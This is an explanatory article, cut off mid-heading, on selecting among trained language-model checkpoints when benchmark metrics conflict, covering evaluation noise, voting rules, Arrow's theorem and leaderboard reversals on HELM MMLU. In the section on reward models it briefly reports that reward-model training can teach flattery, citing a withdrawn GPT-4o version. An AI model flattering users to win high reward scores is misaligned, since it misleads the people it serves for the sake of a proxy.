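# When different evaluation metrics disagree about which trained model is better

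## Choosing among trained models when the metrics conflict

An AI developer who trains a model usually ends up with many versions of it and has to decide which to release or train further. The decision rests on metrics, which include benchmark tests, user trials, expert judgements and anything else that scores or ranks the versions. These metrics seldom agree, so getting a single answer from them requires a selection rule, a procedure that turns their scores or rankings into a chosen model or an overall ranking. The usual rule is to average the scores. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, offers many others, along with proofs about what each can and cannot do.

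### Where the candidates come from

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many thousands of small steps. Developers save copies during training, called checkpoints, and could release any of them. They also repeat the training with a different learning rate (which sets the size of the steps), mix of data, or random seed (which fixes the starting values and the order of the data). Many developers reward the model for good answers late in training, and they can create reward variants by changing the reward signals or the weights on them. They can also average the parameters of several checkpoints to create a new, merged model.

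*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how the Allen Institute for AI chose among trained versions of its open language models. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the team ran one middle stage of training twice in parallel and merged the results. Later, when fine-tuning on worked examples, they trained four versions at different learning rates for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and checking. They used benchmark scores to narrow the candidates, and informal "vibe-test" questions then informed the final choice, a weighted merge of two checkpoints.

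The team scored the smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters, on 17 measures after each of three successive stages of training. It did best after the third stage on 13 measures and after the second stage on the other four. One of those four was the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, where the model scored 74.6% after the second stage and 71.6% after the third. On the 2025 edition, its score rose from 62.7% to 64.6% between the same two stages.

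### Why the rankings differ

Disagreements like these have three sources, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

Some metrics disagree because they measure different qualities. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) compared a checkpoint of their model, Soofi S, with 22 merges of checkpoints from the same training. The merge with the best overall rank was more accurate than the checkpoint in German (80.34% against 80.10%) but less accurate in English (77.28% against 77.39%). If such a conflict is real, the developer has to decide how much English accuracy to give up for better German accuracy, because further testing won't settle it.

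Small gaps between models' scores may also be noise, so metrics can conflict even when the models do not differ. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question, and data noise comes from which questions were sampled for the test. Averaging many answers per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

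Wang uses HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, as an example. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), about 4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores, treated as independent, has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a gap must reach about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging several answers to each problem, lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

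Training also adds noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model, changing only the seed, and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually quote as their error bar. Scores also vary between neighbouring checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on a science test ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. When models score close to the maximum, repeating a test can change their order. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) compared two halves of a set of stored answers to mathematics problems and found that 8 of the 32 model orders in one half were reversed in the other.

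Using more questions, more answers per question and more seeds makes the choice of model less sensitive to noise. Ignoring small gaps in score also helps. For example, *AutoMixAlign* (2025) picks the earliest checkpoint whose score range, plus or minus one standard error, overlaps that of the best-scoring checkpoint.

The remaining source of conflict is that many metrics are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the quality of interest. Two proxies for the same quality can rank models differently even without noise, because each misses something different. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a small model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. Its training loss measured how closely it imitated another model's shortened texts, not whether the agent could still do its work. Among the last five checkpoints, the final one overlapped best with the reference texts, but the developers released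 an earlier one because it was the only one to pass all four of their tests on real workloads. Four tests are few, and luck may have played a part. Still, a longer text-overlap test would not have resolved the conflict, because it would also have measured only imitation. When proxies conflict, it is better to use a measurement closer to the goal, such as a trial in real use or a test that played no part in training.

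### Metrics as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats model comparison as an election in which the models are candidates and each task in a benchmark is a voter that ranks them. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats metrics such as accuracy and speed as the voters, and the mathematics is the same. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) counts anything that ranks the alternatives as a metric, and the full set of these rankings forms the profile.

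The comparison with voting is loose in several places. A fair election respects voters' interests, but metrics have no interests, so it isn't unfair to a mathematics test to give it half the weight of a coding test, or no weight. A metric can also rank the worse model higher, whereas a voter can't be wrong about her own preference.

Developers gain from a high place on a leaderboard. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats tests as voters and models as candidates. Training on a benchmark's tasks is then a form of bribery, in which a developer pays to move one candidate up in some voters' rankings. Whoever assembles the tests also chooses the voters, and including two near-identical mathematics tests is like giving one voter two ballots. Ettinger and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping tasks that rank models alike and averaging within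 each group.

A rule for combining metrics is cardinal if it uses the size of the scores, which show how far one model leads another, and ordinal if it uses only each metric's ranking of the models. Averaging is cardinal, and it makes sense only if a point on one metric is worth as much as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt note that a task with an unusual scale can dominate the average, and that even on equal scales a point may be easier to gain on one task than on another. Ordinal rules avoid the problem of scale, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that none of them can meet a short list of reasonable requirements for every possible set of rankings.

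### One table, several rules

An invented example shows how the main rules work. Three models have taken three tests, each scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | User test | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 61 | 71 | 74 | 3 |
| B | 60 | 66 | 72 | 66 | 5 |
| C | 53 | 64 | 63 | 60 | 1 |

Model A's average score is eight points higher than model B's, entirely because A scores 30 points higher on the mathematics test. B scores higher on the other two tests, by five points and one point.

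The Borda count gives a model one point for each rival it outranks on each metric. A outranks two rivals in mathematics, none in coding and one in the user test, for a total of 3. B scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and C scores 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so B wins. Mean win rate divides these points by the number of comparisons per model. With two rivals and three metrics, that number is six, so the win rates are 5/6 for B, 3/6 for A and 1/6 for C. Without ties, Borda count, mean win rate and average rank always give the same order.

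Pairwise majority compares models two at a time, and the one that more metrics rank higher wins. B beats A by two metrics to one and C by three to none, while A beats C by two to one. B is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other model. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner because they produce a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The Kemeny ranking is the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the metrics' rankings. The order B, A, C has two disagreements, because mathematics puts A above B and coding puts C above A. The orders A, B, C and B, C, A have three each, and the remaining three have six or seven, so B again comes first. Three models have only six possible orders, but with many models, finding the Kemeny winner is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. For that reason, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022)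 left the rule out of their benchmark toolkit in *Vote’n’Rank*.

Pareto dominance compares candidates without weighing one metric against another. Under the definition in *When Metrics Disagree* (2026), one candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. B dominates C, so on these scores the developer can drop C however it weights the metrics. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both stay on the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Choosing between them requires another rule.

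Small changes to the table show where each kind of rule is weak. Suppose the mathematics test were marked out of ten, giving A 9 and B 6. The averages would be 47 for A and 48 for B, so B would win on the average as well, although neither model had changed. The ordinal results would not change. Suppose instead that A and B swapped their user-test scores of 71 and 72, a gap that could easily be noise. Each average would move by a third of a point, but A would become the Condorcet winner, and the Borda count would tie at four points each.

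To choose the data for Soofi S, Droste and colleagues trained small models on 12 mixes and compared them on four metrics. Two were accuracies in per cent, and two were in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Because the scales differed, they averaged each mix's ranks across the four metrics. The winning mix had an average rank of 1.75, and the runner-up had 3.25.

They computed the same statistic for the merged checkpoints but did not follow it. The best merge had an average rank of 3.00 and the existing checkpoint 9.25, yet they kept the existing checkpoint because no merge clearly dominated it. That decision is easier to defend than the ranks suggest, because the checkpoint beat the best merge on both English metrics and lost to it on both German ones, a tie by pairwise majority. The checkpoint's average rank was poor because many similar merges scored slightly higher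 in German, and each one moved it down a place.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Human judgements are often comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a text predictor into an assistant, starts from these comparisons. The developer uses them to train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, so that the marked answer tends to get the higher number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Because the reward model is a proxy for human judgement, this training can also teach the assistant behaviour that wrongly gets high scores, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw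 a version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the comparisons to the numbers. It gives each item a score s and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

Equal scores give each side a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring side 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. In a reward model, the scores are the network's outputs, and training minimises the sum of −log P over people's comparisons.

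The same formula can score whole models. Leaderboards often convert the scores to the Elo scale, on which one unit of s equals about 174 points. *PAN 2* (2026) reports such a study for merged checkpoints of a model that simulates environments. Based on reviewers' preferences, the released version scored 17.7 Elo points above its nearest rival, which on the usual scale means winning about 52.5% of comparisons. The 95% interval for this lead was −34.1 to 90.8 points, equivalent to win rates of about 45% to 63%, so the study did not establish which version was better.

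Bradley–Terry gives each model a single score, so it cannot represent a majority cycle. If every pair is compared equally often, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons, the best fit gives all three models the same score.

### Picking, ranking and passing

Developers use metrics for three easily confused tasks, which are picking the best system, ranking all the systems, and deciding whether any of them is good enough. Rofin and colleagues distinguish the first two. A Condorcet winner identifies the best system but doesn't rank the rest, while a leaderboard has to rank them all. None of the rules above can decide whether a candidate is good enough, because they compare the candidates only with one another. Suppose the developer in the example requires at least 65 on every metric. A fails in coding, B fails in mathematics and C fails on every metric, yet the average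 still picks A and the Borda count still picks B.

The harm from noise also depends on what the evaluation is used for. If two models are nearly equal in quality, picking the wrong one does little harm, though publishing them as first and second may mislead buyers. When the evaluation checks whether a model meets a minimum standard, an error can lead a developer to deploy a model that falls short of it.

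Developers can instead apply a minimum standard separately from the vote. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) recommends treating accuracy as a floor and choosing among models on metrics where the differences are large and statistically significant, which in its main comparison were completeness and coverage. It rejects a plain average of the three metrics because completeness and coverage are not comparable in size, and recommends setting the weights first if a single number is needed. In the invented example, a floor of 60 would remove C and keep A and B, but the developer would still have to decide how many points in coding are worth 30 points in mathematics.

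## Three metrics and no consistent ranking: language models on HELM MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test for language models that covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world history. HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford University, ran it on 23 models and recorded several metrics for each subject. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues searched these records for majority cycles and found one in Formal Logic among three models from 2023 and 2024. The three metrics are accuracy, where higher is better, and response time and answer length, where shorter is better.

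| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106-Preview) | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 (14b) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 (Turbo-0613) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model a developer picks, another beats it on two of the three metrics. The Borda count gives all three models 3 points, because each comes first on one metric, second on another and last on the third.

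This cycle is fragile. The answer to an MMLU question is a single letter, so a length of 1.00 means a bare letter, and Qwen1.5's 2.00 means about one extra character per answer, such as a space, which few users would care about. Without the length metric, Qwen1.5 would dominate GPT-3.5, and the developer would choose between Qwen1.5's speed and GPT-4's accuracy. The cycle also depends on Qwen1.5's nine-point accuracy lead over GPT-3.5, which could be noise. Formal Logic has 126 questions, and if the accuracy scores are treated as independent, a gap between two models has to reach about 12 points to be significant. If a new set of questions reversed the lead, GPT-3.5 would beat both other models and become the Condorcet winner, although GPT-4 is far more accurate.

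Gordienko and colleagues then searched all 57 subjects, using every trio drawn from six metrics: accuracy, response time, two measures of length and two measures of the probability the model assigned to its own text. They found cycles in 51 subjects, counting a subject if any three models formed a cycle on any three metrics. With 22 models and six metrics, each subject has up to 30,800 such combinations, so cycles are easy to find in a large table of results. The search doesn't measure how often a developer comparing a few models will meet one.

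### Arrow's theorem

A cycle is a failure of pairwise majority, so it is natural to look for a better rule. Arrow's theorem limits what that search can find. It concerns ordinal rules, and it allows ties in the metrics' rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions, which read as follows for models and metrics:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile, however the metrics happen to rank the models.
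- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every metric ranks model A above model B, the overall ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: no metric is a dictator, meaning a metric that always prevails when it ranks one model strictly above another.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B. If every metric orders these two the same way in two profiles, the overall order of the two must also be the same.

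With three or more models and a finite number of metrics, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority fails social ordering because it can produce cycles. The Borda count, which orders models by their average rank, fails independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects, adding one model reversed the average-rank order of two others. Ranking by accuracy alone violates non-dictatorship because the other metrics can't change the order. The theorem doesn't cover averaging the scores, which is a cardinal rule and uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

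### The pivotal metric

The usual proof takes a rule that meets the other four conditions and shows that it must have a dictator. John Geanakoplos published short proofs of this kind in 2005, and *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau, 2013) adapts one of them to the choice between scientific theories. Take three models, A, B and C, and put the metrics in any fixed order.

If every metric ranks B last, then B comes last overall by weak Pareto. If B then moves from last place to first on one metric after another, it ends up first on every metric and therefore first overall. The change to one of these metrics, called the pivotal metric, must have put B above A. By IIA, the overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two. B is therefore above A overall whenever the pivotal metric and all earlier ones rank B above A and all later ones rank A above B, but not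 when only the earlier metrics rank B above A.

The next step shows that the pivotal metric can put B above C on its own. Suppose the earlier metrics rank the models B, C, A, while the pivotal metric and the later ones rank them A, B, C. Only the earlier metrics rank B above A, so A ranks at least as high as B overall. Every metric ranks B above C, so B ranks above C overall. Therefore A ranks above C overall.

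Suppose the pivotal metric now ranks the models B, A, C. The other metrics may rank B and C in either order, provided the earlier ones keep both above A and the later ones keep both below it. No metric has changed its order of A and C, so by IIA A stays above C overall. B is now above A overall because the pivotal metric now ranks B above A. B is therefore above C overall, even if every other metric ranks C above B. By IIA, this result does not depend on the position of A, so the overall ranking puts B above C whenever the pivotal metric does.

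The labels were arbitrary, so for any two models X and Y, some metric settles "X above Y" in this way. It must be the same metric for every pair. Suppose one metric settled A above B and another settled B above C. Let the first rank the models C, A, B and the second B, C, A, and let all the others rank C above A. The overall ranking must then have A above B and B above C, and so A above C. But every metric ranks C above A, which contradicts weak Pareto. Nor can one metric settle A above B while another settles B above A, because if the first ranked A higher and the second ranked B higher, the overall ranking would have to put each model above the other. A single metric therefore settles every pair, which makes it a dictator. With more models, the same steps work for each trio.

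### Does a developer have to allow for every profile?

Every step of the proof uses an invented profile and assumes that the rule has to handle it. Arrow wanted a rule that people could adopt before they knew anyone's preferences, so he required an unrestricted domain. With ties allowed, even three models and three metrics have 2,197 possible profiles. This requirement is not always sensible. Arrow noted that if people care only about their own consumption, a rule doesn't need to handle any other kind of preference. Similarly, a metric that counts exact matches with the right answer and one that also ignores stray punctuation will hardly ever rank a set of models in opposite orders.

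Philosophers of science have argued about this condition in a closely related case. Thomas Kuhn wrote in 1977 that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there is no single correct way to weigh these criteria. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treated the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. Arrow's theorem then seemed to imply that there is no acceptable method of choosing between theories, although Kuhn had thought there were many.

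Morreau answered that the criteria cannot rank a given set of theories in every possible way. How well a theory fits the data depends on what the data turn out to be, but which of two theories is simpler is fixed. Morreau illustrated this with a toy model of seven theories judged on fit and simplicity. The model can produce at most 511 profiles, while an unrestricted domain would contain more than two billion.

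Okasha's later reply, *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), accepted that the unrestricted domain was the wrong assumption but denied that this removed the threat. Arrow's other conditions also conflict on many smaller domains. The economist John Weymark worked out the case of two criteria, one fixed and one free to vary, with no ties. Some rule then meets the remaining conditions, but among any three theories, a single criterion decides how at least one pair is ranked.

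Morreau also proved an impossibility result for restricted domains. It covers neutral rules, which depend only on how the criteria order the candidates and not on which candidates they are. If every possible pattern of rankings occurs in some trio of candidates, a neutral rule that satisfies weak Pareto must have a dictator, even if no single trio has more than a few of the patterns.

The range of profiles an AI developer faces depends largely on how often they will use the rule. A developer choosing once among four finished checkpoints faces a narrow range: the profile in the results table and those that a rerun of the tests might produce. Some metrics, such as the number of parameters, cannot vary at all. The range is wider if the developer fixes the rule before seeing the scores, which is a sensible safeguard against choosing whichever rule favours a preferred model. A leaderboard applies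 one rule to hundreds of models and should treat them all alike, so Morreau's neutral version of the theorem is more relevant there.

Okasha's other ways around the theorem also apply to models. The theorem does not cover a choice between two candidates, so an odd number of metrics can always decide between two models by majority if none of them ties. Another option is to rank by the most important criterion and use the rest only to break ties. This makes that criterion a dictator, and Okasha objects that when data are noisy, a slightly better fit may mean nothing. If accuracy came first, a lead of a tenth of a point would override any difference in cost.

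Okasha finds it most promising to use the size of the scores, an idea that comes from the economist Amartya Sen. This requires some way of comparing metrics, but they don't need a common unit. If all scores are positive, percentage changes are enough. On Formal Logic, for example, one could divide accuracy by time and by length, which gives 1.13 for GPT-4, 0.98 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for Qwen1.5. Measuring time in milliseconds would not change the order. The formula still depends on a judgement about what matters, because it halves Qwen1.5's score for one extra character per answer, and Qwen1.5 would come first if length were left out.

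### Profiles that rule out cycles

Gordienko and colleagues worked only with rankings. They asked when pairwise majority gives a ranking without cycles, and examined three kinds of profile on which it always does.

The single-peaked profile is the best known. In such a profile, the models can be placed on a line so that each metric ranks one model first and, on each side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. The Human Aging subject gives an example, with the models listed in their order along the line.

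| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.65% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.41% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 76.23% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

The newer GPT-4 is best on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time and GPT-4-0613 on length. Comparing the models in pairs by the majority of metrics still produces no cycle, because GPT-4-0613 beats the newer GPT-4 on time and length, and GPT-3.5 on accuracy and length.

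The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always happens when the profile is single-peaked and the number of voters (here, metrics) is odd. If the metrics' top-ranked models are lined up, one per metric, the median one beats every other model by majority. Any model to its right ranks lower on every metric whose top model is the median or lies to the left of it, because that model is further from the metric's peak in the same direction. Those metrics are a majority, and the same reasoning covers models to the left. Removing the winner and repeating the process gives the rest of the ranking, because the remaining models still lie on a line with one peak per metric. On Human Aging, GPT-3.5 takes second place because it beats the newer GPT-4 on time and length.

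Rankings of three models are single-peaked exactly when some model never comes last. That model goes in the middle of the line. On Formal Logic, each model comes last on one of the metrics, so no line works. Checkpoints from a single training run are obvious candidates for such a line because they have a natural order in time.

In a group-separable profile, any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. Which group ranks higher can differ between metrics. For example, the large models might all be more accurate than the small ones, while the small ones are all faster. Kenichi Inada proved in the 1960s that majority voting gives a ranking on these profiles when the number of voters, here metrics, is odd. With three models, one of them, say C, must come first or last on every metric, so the metrics that rank C above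 A are exactly those that rank it above B. C therefore beats both or loses to both, which rules out a cycle because C would have to beat one and lose to the other.

The remaining kind of profile is near-consensus, where any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. All the metrics then share one ranking, except that some may swap the same two adjacent models. Majority voting either orders those two or ties them, so no cycle can form. Gordienko and colleagues prove this for any number of metrics from three up.

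### How often real metrics give a ranking

To see how common such profiles are, Gordienko and colleagues compared 83 sets of models on HELM MMLU. They chose 23 of the sets by hand, to mirror comparisons people actually make, and drew the other 60 at random, with three to five models in each. They paired every set with all 42 possible groups of three to six metrics drawn from four accuracy metrics, response time and answer length. The four accuracy metrics differ only in how much extra text or formatting they allow. Applied to each of the 57 subjects, these pairings produced 198,702 profiles.

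Pairwise majority gave a ranking without cycles in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings with the same numbers of models and metrics. Breaking ties at random instead of alphabetically hardly changed the result. Among sets of three metrics, however, the rate depended heavily on what the metrics measured.

| Three metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority gives a ranking |
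|---|---|---|---|
| All accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The 99.94% is less reassuring than it looks, because near-duplicate metrics can avoid cycles by outvoting the others. If two accuracy metrics rank the models identically, the majority ranking is the accuracy ranking, whatever the third metric shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always copies whoever sits nearest. The two of them always form a majority, so Zelig, although he only follows, counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense.

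With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, majority voting gave a ranking for 80.84% of profiles. This figure is a better guide to how majority voting handles real trade-offs, and it is no better than chance. Given the sizes of the 83 model sets, three random rankings would avoid a cycle roughly 80% to 83% of the time. The results for the one set of nine models also suggest that majority voting handles these trade-offs poorly. Across all 20 sets of three metrics, 80.00% of its profiles gave a ranking, against 14.20% for random rankings. But 16 of those 20 metric sets, also 80%, contain at least two accuracy metrics. Since majority voting almost never fails on those, it must have failed on most or all of the profiles with only one accuracy metric.

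This also gives whoever chooses the metrics a simple way to manipulate the outcome without altering any scores. On Human Aging, replacing answer length with a second accuracy metric that ranks the models in the same order as the first changes the winner from GPT-4-0613 to the newer GPT-4. Repeating a metric is legitimate when the purpose is to give it more weight, and Gordienko and colleagues point out that it keeps a single-peaked profile single-peaked. The danger is doing so by accident, because an evaluation suite reports four versions of accuracy and one of speed.

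Small changes in the data can also alter a majority ranking. The researchers repeatedly resampled the test questions for the 3,825 profiles that had given a ranking using accuracy, time and length. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. They also let each model's response time vary by up to 10% in either direction while holding accuracy and length fixed. In 85.54% of the profiles, no such change could displace the winner. Variation of that size is plausible because response times depend partly on hardware and server load. On Human Aging, the length metric ranks GPT-4-0613 first because, over 223 questions, it produced three fewer bytes than GPT-3.5 and six fewer than the newer GPT-4.

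Gordienko and colleagues also ran the same tests on two collections of datasets for conventional classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, and got mixed results. For OpenML, they compared seven classifiers on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. No dataset produced a single-peaked profile and only four produced group-separable ones, yet majority voting gave a ranking on 40. For PMLB, they compared six classifiers on 63 datasets by accuracy and two kinds of robustness to errors in the data, and majority voting gave a ranking on 51.

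The 50% for OpenML and the 93.65% for HELM MMLU are not directly comparable, because most of the HELM sets have only three to five models and cycles become more likely as candidates are added. Three random rankings avoid a cycle 67.57% of the time with five candidates and 14.20% with nine, so OpenML's 50% with seven may be somewhat better than chance. PMLB's metrics probably agree more often because they all concern accuracy under different conditions.

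### A procedure that ends in a shortlist

Gordienko and colleagues turn these results into a procedure. The developer converts each metric's scores into a ranking on each dataset and checks whether each dataset's profile of rankings is single-peaked, group-separable or close to consensus. If every dataset passes, the developer uses majority voting to produce one ranking per dataset, then a further method to find the ranking that best represents them all, much as a median represents a list of numbers.

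If a profile fails all three checks, majority voting may still give a full ranking, and the developer can run the vote to find out. If it doesn't, there may still be a Condorcet winner, which is enough for a developer who wants to release one model. On OpenML, another 21 datasets had a Condorcet winner but no full ranking, which brought the number with a clear winner to 61 of 80. On PMLB, the number was 60 of 63.

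When no model beats all the others, the procedure returns a shortlist called the Smith set, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. The developer reports the shortlist and the conflicting comparisons within it, and chooses a model according to the purpose of the evaluation. If accuracy matters most, the developer takes the most accurate model on the list. The shortlist was smaller than the full set of classifiers on 18 of the 19 remaining OpenML datasets.

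Checking the three conditions adds little for someone who already has the scores, because it is just as easy to run the majority vote and look for cycles. With accuracy, time and length on HELM MMLU, 3,081 of 4,731 profiles met at least one of the conditions, but majority voting produced a ranking for 3,825. The conditions are more useful before testing, when a developer with good reason to expect a single-peaked profile can commit to majority voting and know that it will produce a ranking.

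Developers still have to judge what matters when they choose from the shortlist. On Formal Logic, the shortlist contains all three models, so the choice depends entirely on the final criterion. GPT-4 would be chosen for accuracy, Qwen1.5 for speed and GPT-3.5 for brevity. A developer who picks the criterion after seeing the shortlist is in effect picking the model, so it is safer to write the criterion down in advance.

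Another option is to leave some models unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) compares algorithms for training neural networks by the loss they reach and the time they take. It ranks one algorithm above another only if the first Pareto-dominates the second, and otherwise calls the two incomparable. It then looks for the partial ranking that the test problems support best. On Formal Logic, this approach would leave all three models incomparable, which describes the scores accurately but doesn't help a developer choose a model.

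## How adding a weak model or a noisy task reorders a leaderboard

HELM's earlier leaderboards ranked models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Liang, Mai and colleagues explained this choice in *HELM Lite*, when they released a lighter version of the benchmark in December 2023. Some of its tasks count exact matches with the right answer, while translation uses BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. They thought it dubious to average such different scores, whereas a win means the same thing on any scale. They also acknowledged the drawback that a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

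That dependence can change the order of two models. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, L1, L2 and L3, then add a fourth, L4.

| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking with L4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | L1, L2, L3 | L1, L2, L4, L3 |
| 3 | L2, L3, L1 | L2, L4, L3, L1 |
| 2 | L3, L1, L2 | L3, L1, L2, L4 |

Before L4 is added, L1 and L2 have ten wins each and L3 has seven. Zhang and Hardt's formula also counts each model's comparison with itself, which it can't win, so the win rates are 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27. L2 beats L4 on all nine tasks and L1 beats it on only six, so adding L4 changes their win rates to 19/36 for L2 and 16/36 for L1. (The paper prints 17/36 for L1, but L2 leads either way.) L2 is now ahead of L1, even though the order of the first three models is unchanged on every task. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), one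 of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

This happens because mean win rate in effect counts places. L1 ranks one place above L2 on six tasks, and L2 ranks two places above L1 on the other three, so they tie at six places each. L4 ranks between them on those three tasks, so adding it widens L2's lead there to three places, and L2 wins by nine places to six. In general, an added model gives the higher-ranked of two models one extra win on each task where it ranks between them. It can therefore change their order only if it beats one of them on some tasks, so a model that comes last on every task can't change the order of the others.

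Pairwise majority satisfies IIA because it compares two models using only those two models' results, but here it produces a cycle. L1 beats L2 by six tasks to three, L2 beats L3 by seven to two, and L3 beats L1 by five to four.

Gordienko and colleagues found a real case in HELM's results for the MMLU subject High School World History. They took the 15 most accurate models and ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 (72b) fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2 (13b), it came last, but Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 both moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama-2 was less accurate than all the others, so adding it didn't change their accuracy ranks. But it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on response time and GPT-3.5 did not.

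Adding a model can change the gap between two others by at most one place per metric, so Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 must already have been nearly tied, with rank totals no more than two apart. The 44 subjects with such reversals include every subject where any of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The count therefore shows that near-ties are easily reversed, but not that the top of the ranking usually changes.

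### Near-copies and model families

L4 ranks directly below L2 on every task, as a slightly worse copy of L2 would. Perlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found the same effect in HELM results for 37 models on 16 groups of tasks. The two leading models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere's lower-ranked Medium model.

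Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common, because developers now release several sizes of each model. Different sizes of the same model have similar strengths, and the largest tends to beat the smaller ones on everything. The first HELM Lite leaderboard had 31 models, including three sizes each of Aleph Alpha's Luminous, AI21's J2 and Meta's Llama 2.

They also give an example in which one model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tasks and another scores 12, 12 and 8. The second wins by two tasks to one. If a third model scores 9 on every task, the first model beats it three times and the second beats it twice, so the first two tie at four wins each. Adding a second copy of the third model puts the first ahead, seven wins to six. The first two models' average scores, 10 and 10.67, don't change.

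In general, if a developer enters a copy that ranks directly below its own model on every task, the model gains one win relative to a rival for each task on which it already beats that rival. A model that beats each rival on at least one task can therefore reach first place with enough copies, however far behind it starts. Perlitz and colleagues point out that a developer could make such copies by adding one wrong sentence to the model's output on each group of tasks, though they don't expect anyone to do so. It would also be hard to get many copies accepted on a leaderboard like HELM, whose maintainers choose and run the models. Mean win rate may still hold up better than an average score when developers train on the tasks themselves.

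A developer can also gain by leaving out results, because HELM averaged each model's win rate over only the tasks for which that model had scores. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has a mean of 0.6, which rises to 0.9 if the last result is missing. Leaving out a low score raises an average score in the same way.

Perlitz and colleagues also call mean win rate unreliable, but part of their evidence concerns the choice of tasks and questions, which might have made an average score just as unstable. They repeatedly drew 16 task groups at random from HELM's 16, allowing repeats, and concluded that a different choice of tasks could easily have produced a different ranking and winner. When they redrew the questions instead, neighbouring models near the top swapped places in 22% of draws. Treating the 40 smaller datasets within the groups as separate tasks reduced that figure to 14%.

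### How a task loses influence in an average

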